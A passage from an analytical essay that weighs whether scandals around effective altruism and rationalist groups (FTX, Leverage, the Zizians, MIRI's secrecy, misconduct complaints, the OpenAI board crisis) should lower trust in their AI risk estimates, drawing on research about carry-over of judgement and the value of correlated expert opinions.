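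If four people each have a one-in-four chance of siding with Dill, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. The objector then hears a sincere opinion from a friend without knowing that Dill picked it from four, like someone who hears about ten heads but not about the other ten tosses.

The Zizians are the most notorious of the groups and the hardest to learn about. They are named after Jack LaSota, who goes by "Ziz" and whom the authorities call their leader. Investigators have linked the group to six deaths since 2022. One member died during an attack on Curtis Lind, a Californian landlord. Lind was later killed, and prosecutors attribute the killing to Maximilian Snyder, an associate of the group. The parents of another member, Michelle Zajko, died in a shooting at their home in Pennsylvania. A border agent, David Maland, and a Zizian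 died in a shootout in Vermont.

None of these cases had reached trial by February 2026 (The Independent, *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*). In June a prosecutor charged Zajko with murdering her parents, which she has denied (WTOP News, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, 2026). Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder in the Vermont case and could face the death penalty. A hearing in September was the first in that case for more than a year (Keays, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, 2026). LaSota is awaiting trial on a federal gun charge. Even Ngo, who is openly hostile to LaSota, acknowledges that she faces no charge over any of the killings (*Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*). Her lawyers deny that she and her friends have formed a cult.

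Many academics who study abusive groups think that threats, isolation and lack of sleep control the members, and that the doctrine is a rationalisation. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that in their groups the beliefs were the core of the problem. Brennan thinks the same of the Zizians, and blames their violence on an obscure version of decision theory (the study of how to choose rationally) under which one should always escalate when threatened. Such a policy may deter threats, but only from people who know about it, and a stranger usually won't. Brennan's evidence that belief could be enough without coercion is that Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota before his arrest beyond reading her blog.

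Brennan connects the groups' beliefs to habits that rationalists encourage in each other. They try to "take ideas seriously", which means noticing what a belief implies and acting on it, and to have "agency", which means pursuing goals even by unusual or rule-breaking means. Someone with both habits and a false theory can do a lot of damage. The researchers at Leverage reorganised their lives around a mistaken theory of the mind, whereas another psychologist might just have published a bad paper. Rationalists also distrust conventional experts, and Brennan argues that this can leave them looking for somebody wiser to follow. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in both Leverage and the Zizians, told Brennan, "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

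Fear of AI also played a part. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity, and who lacks the skills to help prevent it, may join any project that promises to make them useful. An interviewee familiar with the Zizians said the stakes made small things seem very big and big things seem no bigger than small ones, so that a gunfight with police could feel like an argument about the dishes.

The most useful finding for judging the AI estimates is Brennan's observation that groups did better when their work had some contact with the outside world. An outside task gives people a way to discover that they are wrong. At Leverage, the team that started a cryptocurrency called Reserve was more functional than the teams that spent ten hours at a time examining one another's minds. Members of Benton House, an early rationalist group house, told Brennan about learning to drive and getting a first programming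 job. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clear thinking, works on psychology, but it mostly tries new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and has dropped techniques that didn't seem to help.

The comparison doesn't prove that outside tasks keep people sane, because steadier people may choose practical work and people in distress may be drawn to long conversations about their feelings. Many members of the dysfunctional groups were poor, traumatised or mentally ill before they joined, and some had nowhere else to go. Leverage also moved people around, which could have concentrated the worst-suited in a few teams. Brennan replies that vulnerability can't fully explain the dysfunction, citing a Benton House resident who arrived depressed, lonely and unemployed and did well there.

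Brennan's evidence has other limits. Ten interviews are few for three groups, and Brennan is a rationalist whose interviewees included former partners and the father of a child's best friend. That closeness won the trust of people who often avoid outsiders, but it may also have affected which questions came up. There are no former Zizians to interview. Brennan concedes that anything said about the group's inner life is speculative, yet calls the evidence for the decision-theory explanation unequivocal. The interviewees may also overrate the power of ideas, since rationalists pride themselves on acting on theirs. According to Associated Press' *Competency review ordered for leader of cultlike Zizians group* (2026), LaSota's lawyer offered a different sort of explanation in March 2026, telling a judge that LaSota might be too mentally ill to stand trial, though LaSota objected.

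One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only dysfunctional in more interesting ways. If so, these groups are not evidence of anything special about the community, and it matters how often comparable groups go wrong. However common such failures are, Leverage is strong evidence that people with rationalist habits can reason their way to absurd conclusions once they have cut themselves off from outsiders. The Zizians may have done the same, but their case is much weaker evidence about the thousands of people who rejected them.

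Brennan also observes that rationalists' clearest successes have been about events in the outside world, and gives COVID-19 and the early warnings about AI as examples. The AI warnings can't be counted as a success here, because their reliability is in question, but the pandemic example is fair.

### Taylor's account of MIRI and CFAR

Defenders can treat Leverage as an outlier because it was on poor terms with much of the community, but they can't do that with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. In October 2021 Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, published an essay on LessWrong about her time in and around MIRI and CFAR. She was responding to a former member's account of Leverage, and she thought her own experience had been similar in important ways.

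Taylor described an atmosphere of secrecy and dread, in which researchers kept their work from outsiders and sometimes from each other because they feared their results could help someone build a dangerous AI. She had a psychotic episode in 2017 and knew others in the same circles who had suffered breakdowns. She also wrote that when she was considering a blog post on when advanced AI would arrive, people discouraged her because they thought open discussion among rationalists might make it arrive sooner.

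Her essay drew hundreds of comments, many from people who knew the organisations well. Several called the comparison with Leverage misleading. Scott Alexander argued that her breakdown had more to do with a separate circle of friends, whose ideas he thought dangerous for vulnerable people, than with MIRI. Taylor disputed his version. Readers who weren't there can't easily tell what caused one person's illness, and the answer wouldn't tell them much about AI anyway, just as the breakdowns medical school causes in some students don't show that doctors are wrong about anatomy.

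The secrecy matters more, and MIRI confirmed part of it in 2018, when it announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default. A researcher who sincerely believes that AI could kill everyone has reason to be cautious about publishing, as does a virologist who finds a way to make a pathogen more contagious. But outsiders can't correct mistakes in work they never see. The discouraged blog post is more troubling, if Taylor remembers it correctly, because most AI risk estimates depend on when advanced AI will arrive, and readers would have seen only the forecasts of people who ignored the advice. Of all the episodes, this one bears most directly on how the community formed its beliefs about AI, but it rests on one person's recollection.

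### Misconduct excused by the mission

In February 2023 Alter reported in Time that seven women connected to effective altruism said they had experienced sexual harassment, coercion or assault within the community. A month later Ellen Huet reported further allegations in Bloomberg Businessweek from the Bay Area circles concerned with AI risk. Both journalists spoke to women who thought people had played down misconduct because the mission mattered more. Most of these allegations never went to court.

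The organisations have admitted to some failures. After Alter's article appeared, a trustee of Effective Ventures identified himself as the man in one of its accounts and resigned. The Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team, which deals with complaints, had known of the incident since 2021, and he had remained a trustee. CFAR has acknowledged mistakes in dealing with Dill, the leader of Black Lotus. In 2018, a panel that handled disputes among CFAR's alumni investigated a complaint about him and sided with him. CFAR banned him later that year, after more accounts of his behaviour became public.

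Critics suspect that people dismiss complaints about someone when they think his work is important enough. Suppose an organiser believes that one researcher's work lowers the probability of human extinction by one in a billion. With about eight billion people alive, his work saves eight lives on average. She can then tell herself that almost any complaint about him matters less than keeping him working. According to Brennan, Dill's followers reasoned similarly. Dill had persuaded some of them that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, so they thought no amount of their time, money or emotional energy was too much to give him.

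The organiser's calculation has at least two faults. Nobody can measure an effect of one in a billion, so she can choose whatever figure excuses him. She also leaves out most of the harm, such as the women who will leave AI safety because of him and the donors who will stop trusting the organisation. A person who calculates this way is choosing inputs to fit the conclusion she wants, which is motivated reasoning.

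Even so, these episodes are weaker evidence about AI estimates than they may seem. The organiser excuses the researcher because she thinks extinction is a serious danger, but that doesn't show she reached this belief by bad reasoning. Someone who had estimated the danger perfectly could make the same excuse. Universities, churches and film studios have protected valuable men without any theory of extinction, so critics don't need one to explain what happened here. Embarrassment would explain much of it, since colleagues in this movement are often also friends, housemates or partners.

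The complaints are better evidence of how information spreads. If people will keep quiet about a colleague's misconduct to protect the mission, they may also keep quiet about doubts that would damage it. But Alter and Huet reported silence about people's behaviour, so a critic would need separate evidence that people kept quiet when they doubted the arguments.

### Two boards

Effective Ventures' trustees were responsible for making sure the charity took care in dealing with its donors. Beckstead was a trustee while he ran the Future Fund, which gave the charity money, and MacAskill was a trustee while he advised the fund. Both men stepped aside from decisions about FTX after it collapsed, but until then the charity's oversight had depended partly on two people with strong reasons to think well of Bankman-Fried.

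Critics reasonably call this arrangement insular. A trustee from a bank or an accounting firm might have asked who audited FTX, or why one man controlled both an exchange and a hedge fund that traded on it. But small charities commonly recruit trustees they already know, and people can have a conflict of interest without believing anything false. Beckstead could have had accurate doubts about Bankman-Fried and still found it awkward to raise them. The arrangement is mainly a failure of governance. It is evidence about how people formed their beliefs only to the extent that those with overlapping roles heard fewer objections from each other than they would have heard from strangers.

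Some critics count the crisis at OpenAI as another failure. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Two of the four directors who removed him had links to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley was a trustee of Effective Ventures. To these critics, the directors seemed so worried about AI that they nearly destroyed a company worth tens of billions of dollars without planning what to do next.

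Almost every part of that description is disputed. The other two directors who voted against Altman were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora, and neither was known as an effective altruist. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The lawyers also thought that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. If the lawyers were right about the motive, the directors' views on AI risk explain little of why they fired him.

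People also disagree about whether OpenAI's directors misjudged Altman or only mishandled his removal. The directors told staff and investors very little, but a board can be right about a chief executive and still explain its decision badly. A critic who cites both boards must also account for opposite errors, since Effective Ventures' trustees trusted a powerful ally too much, while OpenAI's directors, on the critic's telling, trusted Altman too little. The most plausible shared fault is that both boards consulted too few outsiders, but that is also common on boards with no connection to effective altruism.

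### The cases by fault

| Fault the case could reveal | Case | Best rival explanation | Strength as evidence about belief formation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much trust in an impressive ally | Leaders' support for Bankman-Fried | He also deceived investors, journalists and forecasters | Moderate |
| Isolation from outside criticism | Leverage Research | Troubled people gathered in the worst teams | Strong for Leverage, weaker for the community |
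| Isolation from outside criticism | Black Lotus | A manipulative leader | Moderate for its members, weak for the community |
| Isolation from outside criticism | Secrecy at MIRI, in Taylor's account | Sincere caution about dangerous research | Moderate if her account is accurate |
| Isolation from outside criticism | Effective Ventures' board | Small charities often recruit trustees they know | Weak |
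| Acting on abstract arguments without restraint | The Zizians | Mental illness and lack of sleep | Possibly strong for the group, very weak for the community |
| Acting on abstract arguments without restraint | Bankman-Fried's fraud | Ordinary dishonesty | Weak |
| Motivated reasoning about the mission | Handling of sexual misconduct complaints | Many institutions protect valued men | Weak, unless people also hid doubts about AI |
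| Poor judgement under fear of AI | OpenAI's board | Directors had lost trust in Altman for other reasons | Very weak |

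## Test whether bad judgement carries over to another field

The fact that people misjudged Bankman-Fried suggests they also misjudged AI only if the same fault affects how they think about technology. Cowen argued from the first failure to the second in two sentences. His critics replied that he was comparing different skills, and both sides argued mostly by analogy. Researchers have measured how far some faults carry over from one part of a person's life to another, but not to forecasts about AI.

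### The replies to Cowen

In 2023 Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, set out an argument for putting less trust in all of effective altruists' unconventional beliefs, although he didn't accept it. Many effective altruists had thought that they reasoned unusually well. If they did, they should have been more likely than most people to see through Bankman-Fried. But he deceived them as thoroughly as he deceived professional investors, journalists and the crypto industry, so perhaps they reason no better than those groups.

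Todd conceded part of this. He decided that effective altruists judge character about as well as other people, or possibly worse, because kind people may project their own good intentions onto others. He advised relying on conventional wisdom and base rates for questions such as how to run an organisation or how common fraud is. He also agreed that effective altruists shouldn't be left to manage existential risks on humanity's behalf. But he thought that judging a donor's character was very different from judging which problems threaten the world. He argued that if a pandemic researcher fails to notice that her partner is having an affair, nobody should take her warnings about pandemics much less seriously. He said he was unsure about this.

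Scott Alexander made a similar point with a parody of press coverage. After a gunman wounds a UN climatologist, a journalist asks why anyone should trust the climatologist's models, which run to the year 2200, when he couldn't predict a shooting in his own neighbourhood. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader objected that effective altruists had claimed to know better than ordinary donors and had then been "just as easily suckered" as anyone. Another asked whether effective altruists had ever claimed to be experts on the solvency of crypto exchanges.

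Other effective altruists, debating the parody online, changed the story to find where its argument would fail. One replaced the shooting with something closer to the climatologists' field, a hurricane that injures a whole group of them, and still wouldn't have trusted their long-range models less. Another said he would trust a climate organisation less if it built its headquarters on a flood plain, bought no insurance and lost the building, because it would have misjudged a climate risk to itself.

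A third commenter imagined a forecaster who warns of a new "pigeon flu" and whose technical arguments are too hard to follow. A listener could discover that the forecaster had been badly wrong about several earlier epidemics, had made elementary mistakes in a statistics paper, or was terrible at video games. Each would be some evidence of poor general competence, but the bad epidemic forecasts would matter most and the video games hardly at all. The commenter compared the failure to foresee FTX's collapse to the mistakes in the statistics paper. He thought Cowen had made that failure look more like the bad epidemic forecasts by using the phrase "existential risk" for both the end of a charitable fund and the end of humanity.

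That comparison seems about right. Cowen's argument depends only on a weak version of carry-over, in which a serious failure in one field slightly lowers one's opinion of a person's judgement in all others. In another Marginal Revolution post that month, he suggested treating FTX's collapse as one data point among many, and called it a "red flag" if someone's first reaction was to condemn effective altruism, philosophy or crypto more strongly.

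### Where the analogies break down

Todd's pandemic researcher is easy to defend because her warnings rest on data such as case counts and genetic sequences, which her partner can't affect and her colleagues can check. Her position would be weaker if friends had told her about the affair and she had refused to listen, because she might treat critics of her pandemic models the same way. It would be weaker still if her partner ran the laboratory that supplied her data. The leaders who reportedly dismissed the warnings about Alameda are more like the researcher who wouldn't listen than the one in Todd's example.

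Unlike someone who forecasts AI risk, Alexander's climatologist can also run his model on past decades and compare the results with recorded temperatures. Readers can trust the model because of those comparisons, even if they know little about him. Beckstead had no such model for AI. When a forecaster has to combine many uncertain considerations in his head, his estimate depends more on his general judgement, so evidence about that judgement matters more.

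Spotting fraud and estimating AI risk require some of the same habits, but they also require different knowledge and different ways of getting it.

| Requirement | Spotting the fraud at FTX | Estimating AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scepticism towards allies | Questioning a generous donor | Questioning arguments made by respected colleagues |
| Attention to unlikely disasters | Asking whether the donor might be a criminal | Asking how an AI system might escape control |
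| Resistance to status | Discounting wealth and admiring press coverage | Discounting the reputations of famous researchers |
| Knowledge | Accounting and crypto exchanges | Machine learning, security and economics |
| Feedback | Past frauds to learn from | No past AI catastrophe to learn from |
| Access to concealed facts | Essential, because Bankman-Fried lied about customers' money | Sometimes useful, but the main difficulty is that the events lie in the future |

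The community's record on unlikely disasters supports its defenders. Its members spent years imagining remote ways in which AI could end civilisation, but they evidently didn't apply that habit to their own finances. If the habit didn't carry over from AI to finance, their bad judgement about finance may not carry over to AI.

The lack of feedback on extinction forecasts supports the critics' case more. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that people can develop reliable intuitions only in settings regular enough to predict, and only if they can learn from their mistakes. A fraud investigator can study hundreds of old cases, but nobody can practise forecasting human extinction, so a forecaster who trusts his friends too much or finds elaborate arguments too convincing may never discover it.

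Estimating AI risk also involves judging people. The chance of a catastrophe depends partly on whether a company's executives would release a dangerous system despite warnings, and whether they would tell regulators the truth. This part of the estimate most resembles the judgement that failed at FTX. Someone who trusted Bankman-Fried too much might also trust the head of an AI company too much, which would make their estimate of the risk too low.

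### Research on honesty

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether honesty is a stable trait or depends on the situation. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. A child's honesty in one situation only weakly predicted honesty in another.

In 2015 hackers published the customer records of Ashley Madison, a dating site for married people who want affairs, which made it possible to study the same question in adults. Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019), in *Personal Infidelity and Professional Conduct in 4 Settings*, used these records to measure private dishonesty. They studied 11,235 police officers, financial advisers, senior executives and defendants in cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They matched people with a history of misconduct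 to others of similar age, gender and experience who had none (University of Texas at Austin, *Marital Infidelity and Professional Misconduct Linked, Study Shows*). Financial advisers with a history of misconduct, and the SEC defendants, were about twice as likely as the comparison groups to have used the site.

In an earlier working paper, *Do Personal Ethics Influence Corporate Ethics?* (2016), the three finance professors searched for the executives of American public companies among the site's paying customers and accepted a match only if both name and address agreed. This gave them 36 chief executives and 38 chief financial officers in their main sample. They counted a company as misbehaving if it had misstated its accounts or had faced a shareholder lawsuit that the court didn't dismiss. Companies run by the site's customers were more than twice as likely to misbehave.

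Griffin and colleagues also found 108 other top executives who had used the site, but their use didn't predict company misconduct. If the same holds for charities and research groups, misconduct by the people in charge is stronger evidence about an organisation than misconduct by others in it.

In an interview, *Marriage Cheaters More Likely to Misbehave at Work*, the researchers said their findings are evidence against the view that ethics depend on the situation. The findings suggest that dishonesty at home and at work often go together, but private dishonesty doesn't reliably predict how any one person will behave at work. If 5% of companies misbehave in a typical year, and the rate is twice as high among those run by the site's customers, 90% of the customers' companies still don't misbehave. The researchers also acknowledge that some unmeasured difference between the companies could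 explain the link.

None of this concerns accuracy. The 2016 paper comes closest when it compares ordinary business decisions. Companies run by the site's customers invested somewhat less than others but spent about the same on acquisitions, dividends and research. This doesn't show whether their decisions were good, but it does suggest that unfaithful executives aren't unusual in every respect.

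### Fraud and honest mistakes

A study of company accounts comes closer to separating dishonesty from error. In *Executives' "off-the-job" behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk*, Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015) tested whether executives' private behaviour predicted false financial statements. They checked executives' legal records for offences including drink-driving, domestic violence and traffic violations, and treated a record as a sign of weak self-control and disregard for the law.

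In an early draft from 2011, Davidson and colleagues compare 110 companies that the SEC had accused of fraud with 110 similar companies that it hadn't. About 20% of the chief executives at the fraud companies had a record when the fraud began, against 5% at the others. If those rates held generally and 1% of all companies committed such frauds, about 4% of companies whose chief executive had a record would commit one, which is four times the overall rate but still low.

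A chief executive's legal record predicted fraud, but in their summary of the research, Davidson and colleagues report no relation between that record and unintentional errors in the company's accounts. This weakens the argument from Bankman-Fried's crimes to errors about AI, because a sign of dishonesty didn't help to predict honest mistakes even within the same company's accounts.

Companies whose chief executives owned luxury cars, boats or houses made more accounting errors, and other insiders at those companies committed more fraud, though the chief executives themselves were no more likely to commit it. Both problems grew the longer these executives stayed. Davidson and colleagues think such executives supervise people less strictly, and they found some evidence that their boards monitored less closely too.

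If the explanation is right, lax supervision predicts honest error better than dishonesty does. The overlapping roles at Effective Ventures and the Future Fund would then be more relevant to the community's accuracy than the fraud itself. But accounting errors are still very different from errors in AI forecasts, because better supervision of invoices wouldn't improve anyone's estimate of extinction risk. A closer equivalent would be an AI research group in which nobody checks the senior people's arguments.

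The samples were small because background checks are expensive, and they included only frauds that the SEC had detected. Executives with certain habits may also choose to work for certain kinds of companies. The researchers tried to rule out these last two problems and got similar results.

### Research on reasoning biases

Cowen's inference is about judgement, so studies of people's reasoning test it more directly. In 2007 Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff gave 360 people seven tests of decision-making. One test measured whether rewording a choice changed people's answers, another whether they stuck with failing plans because of what they had already spent, and another whether their confidence matched their accuracy. People who did well on one test tended to do somewhat better on the others. High overall scorers also reported fewer of the setbacks that often follow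 from bad decisions, even after the researchers allowed for cognitive ability.

These results support the forum critics. Competence in making decisions seems to be partly general, so a failure in one field is some evidence about another. But the links between the tests were modest, so that evidence is weak.

Suppose a reader used to think that the community's judgement was one standard deviation above average, both about people and about AI, which would make it better than about 84% of people at each. After FTX, she concludes that it is only average at judging people. If the correlation between the two skills is 0.3, her estimate of its judgement about AI should fall by 0.3 standard deviations to 0.7, which is still better than about 76% of people. If the correlation is 0.6, her estimate should fall to 0.4, which is better than about 66%. Nobody has measured the correlation between judging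 donors and judging AI risk, so these numbers only illustrate how the update depends on it.

Motivated reasoning, by contrast, seems not to carry over from one issue to another. In 2003 Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich asked 112 university students to write arguments for and against their own opinions on three public issues. On every issue, they gave more arguments for their own side, but how one-sided a student was on one issue didn't predict how one-sided she was on the others. Students with greater cognitive ability were no less biased. Stanovich has since argued that this bias depends less on the person than on how strongly she holds the particular belief.

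If he is right, someone who excuses a valued colleague's misconduct isn't especially likely to be biased about AI too. But people who have built their careers and friendships around AI risk often hold strong beliefs about it, so we would expect some bias even without a scandal. We would expect the same of engineers who have built their careers on developing AI quickly.

### Whether a missed danger means more danger

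Todd also drew the opposite lesson from Cowen's argument, saying that if people so preoccupied with risk had overlooked one, everybody should worry more about dangers that nobody has noticed. One participant in the forum debate pointed out that effective altruists had already tried to allow for such dangers. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unforeseen human-made causes at about 1 in 30 over the next century, compared with 1 in 10 for AI.

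A reader who accepts Ord's figures might respond to FTX by doubling the estimated chance of an unforeseen catastrophe to 1 in 15. The reply therefore gives her a reason to raise her estimate of the total risk over the century, but not her estimate for AI, which would still be 1 in 10.

Someone could extend the argument by saying that AI may go wrong in ways forecasters haven't imagined, which would raise an estimate built by adding up specific scenarios. It would have less effect on an estimate like Beckstead's, which covers loss of control however it happens and should already include some allowance for surprises. Forecasters can also fail to imagine reasons for optimism, such as a cheap safeguard or an institution that responds well. FTX is one example of an overlooked threat, and it doesn't show whether the community has overlooked more threats from AI or more protections against them.

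### Which faults could carry over

Too much trust in impressive allies is the fault most likely to carry over. Anyone who estimates AI risk has to decide which experts to believe, because few people can check every technical claim. Todd thought that a halo effect had made him too favourable to FTX, and that others had found it hard to criticise a member of their own group, especially when their careers might suffer. The same pressures can stop people from challenging a respected colleague's weak argument about AI. They do more damage the more a forecaster relies on colleagues' opinions instead of evidence she has examined herself.

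Isolation can affect a group's judgement on any subject it discusses, but it doesn't automatically spread from one group to another. Leverage's researchers stopped hearing from outsiders, but an AI safety researcher who publishes her work and argues with sceptics still hears from them, even if she once shared a house with people from Leverage. A critic therefore has to show that the people who produced the AI estimates were isolated too. MIRI's secrecy is relevant to that question, but the rituals at Leverage are not.

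The habit of taking abstract arguments too seriously carries over only in part. Todd distinguishes between holding a radical belief with great confidence and being willing to break important norms because of it. He thinks the willingness to break norms was the more important part of what went wrong at FTX. That willingness makes a person dangerous without making her forecasts inaccurate. Too much confidence in a chain of abstract reasoning, however, is a fault of judgement, and it could distort an AI risk estimate as easily as it distorted Leverage's theory of the mind. The best evidence of this overconfidence would be AI forecasters who stay just as confident when someone finds a gap in their argument.

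The other faults have little to do with AI. Ignorance of crypto exchanges doesn't affect an analysis of machine learning. Failing to ask whether a donor is honest is a serious oversight, but the community has clearly asked whether AI is dangerous. Dishonesty would matter only if the forecasters were publishing probabilities they didn't believe, and the Future Fund's offer of prizes for changing its mind suggests that it believed its own.

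## Count the independent opinions behind the estimates

Trusting impressive allies too much can distort a forecaster's AI risk estimate only if the estimate is partly based on their views. If ten researchers study the evidence separately and all put the risk near 15%, their agreement strongly supports that figure. But if nine of them adopted the figure from the tenth, the ten estimates represent only about one independent opinion.

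### Agreement among people who copy one another

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), asks how a novice should choose between experts who disagree about a subject she can't judge herself. He argues that siding with the larger group isn't always right, and gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as he is, since they hold the same opinions, but a novice who has already heard the guru learns nothing more by polling them. Similarly, a rumour doesn't become more credible when more people repeat it, if they all heard it from the same source and believed it uncritically.

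Goldman proves the point with probabilities, and made-up numbers can illustrate the proof. Suppose an expert endorses a claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Her endorsement is four times as probable if the claim is true, so a novice who started at 50% should move to 80%. If a second, equally reliable expert works separately and agrees, the odds multiply by four again, and the novice should move to 94%. But if the second expert goes along with the first 90% of the time whether or not the claim is true, his agreement is equally probable either way, so the novice should stay at 80%.

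Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Even if he agreed with the first expert only 40% of the time, his agreement would add no evidence as long as he was equally likely to agree whether the claim was true or false.

A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. If he agrees 90% of the time when it is true and 60% when it is false, a novice who was 80% confident in the claim can become about 86% confident. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second expert may have his own evidence, such as a separate experiment, or he may have looked for objections the first expert hadn't considered and found that they failed. Many people who worry about AI learned the arguments from a few writers, so their agreement adds most if they tested those arguments.

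Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's choice of guru can carry information. If a chemist compared five gurus' work before she chose one, her choice is some evidence that he is the best of the five. A hundred followers who chose him because he was already famous provide much less evidence.

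### What ten correlated estimates are worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, that smaller number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of estimates and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between any two people's errors. If ρ is 0, ten estimates count as ten. If ρ is 1, they count as one. If ρ is 0.6, they carry the weight of 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6 independent estimates.

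Each person's error has a part that everyone shares and a part that is theirs alone. With a correlation of 0.6, the shared part makes up 60% of the variance, the usual measure of how widely errors spread, and the individual part makes up 40%. Averaging ten estimates reduces the individual part to 4%, because individual errors tend to cancel out, but leaves the shared part at 60%. The average therefore has 64% of one person's variance, about the same as the average of 1.6 independent estimates (1 / 0.64 ≈ 1.6).

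| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Value of 10 estimates | Value of 100 estimates | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Clemen and Winkler call the loss of precision "remarkably large" and note that extra sources can very quickly stop adding much. At a correlation of 0.6, adding ninety forecasters to a group of ten adds about as much as a tenth of one independent forecaster.

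The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate, that errors are equally correlated between every pair of people, that nobody is biased in a known direction, and that the reader takes an unweighted average. Agreement alone isn't evidence of correlated errors. Ten good doctors will often agree that a leg is broken because it is broken.

Real groups contain cliques, so the assumption of equal correlation rarely holds. Suppose eight out of ten people share one forecaster's opinion and the other two worked separately. A plain average of the ten is worth only about 1.5 independent estimates, because it counts the popular forecaster's error eight times. A reader who knows which opinions are shared can count each of the three sources once, and that average is worth three independent estimates.

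Nobody has measured ρ for estimates of extinction risk, and nobody could measure it directly without knowing how wrong the estimates were. The 0.6 is only an illustration. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, consider a decision-maker who understands each source but doesn't know how the sources are correlated. If there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff relies on one source and ignores the rest. This strategy is extremely cautious because it guards against the worst possible correlation, and it may waste good information. Still, the result is a reason not to draw much confidence from a long list of worried people.

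### Whom people followed in 2022

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke suspected that the community was making this mistake about AI timelines, or forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. He thought few people who reported timelines had formed independent impressions. They might all be learning from each other's forecasts when those forecasts were all based on the views of the same ten or so people.

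One commenter on Clarke's post remembered asking over a dozen people in 2018 why they expected AI to reach some milestone soon. They said that smart people they trusted had told them. He spoke to a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from others, and the claim traced back to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The dozen people had all passed on one opinion. The commenter had forgotten what the milestone was, but he recalled that AI reached it about a year later.

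In October 2022 Clarke ran a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong that asked people whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. The 91 respondents most often named their own independent impressions and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as any other answer. Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had written a report that forecast AI progress by comparing the computation used to train AI systems with estimates based on biology, such as the computation done by a human brain.

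The next four were Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI; the alignment researcher Paul Christiano; Yudkowsky; and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Respondents named each of these four at least roughly twice as often as anyone further down the list. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third hardly changed the results.

Some of these people rely on similar assumptions or arguments, so Clarke and a colleague also grouped them. They put Cotra, her report, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster, Yudkowsky and MIRI in another, and Kokotajlo alone in a third. This reduced the five most popular people, apart from the respondents themselves, to three clusters. Clarke and his colleague presented this as one of several reasonable groupings. A mistake in an assumption shared by a cluster would affect everyone in it, even if they hadn't copied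 each other.

The survey supports the suspicion that a few people had a lot of influence, but it can't show how much. The respondents chose to take part, so they probably don't represent the forum's users, let alone everyone who works on AI risk. They ranked their sources but didn't say how much weight they gave each one. Some of the less popular sources may have deferred to Cotra or Yudkowsky, in which case the results understate how concentrated opinion was.

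The number of people who named themselves may be too high. Rationalists admire people who think things through, and admitting that you have no view of your own is uncomfortable even in an anonymous survey. People can also be sincerely wrong about whether they formed a view themselves. Another commenter on Clarke's post described how someone can hear a technical reason for an early date and believe it changed their mind, when it really gave them an excuse to trust the speaker.

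Clarke also asked about timelines rather than extinction, and someone could take her date from Cotra but decide for herself whether the AI that arrives then would be dangerous. The survey is four years old and closed shortly before the release of ChatGPT brought many new people into the subject. Kokotajlo became much better known in 2025 for co-writing the scenario AI 2027, so a repeat of the survey might well rank the names differently.

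Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. In this pilot, one person did all the coding, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs from 0 to 27.8%. If the result holds up, separate experiments on the same claim are uncommon in the field. Two forecasters who rely on the same paper would then share any mistake in it, even if they had never met.

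### The dispute over Yudkowsky

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay suggesting that humanity was virtually certain to die from AI and could at best hope to "die with dignity". It contained little new argument, but it frightened many people. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel took the reaction as a sign of how much weight people gave to Yudkowsky's opinion alone. Garfinkel put the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. He argued that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky on the size of the risk any more than to other smart people who had thought about it for a long time.

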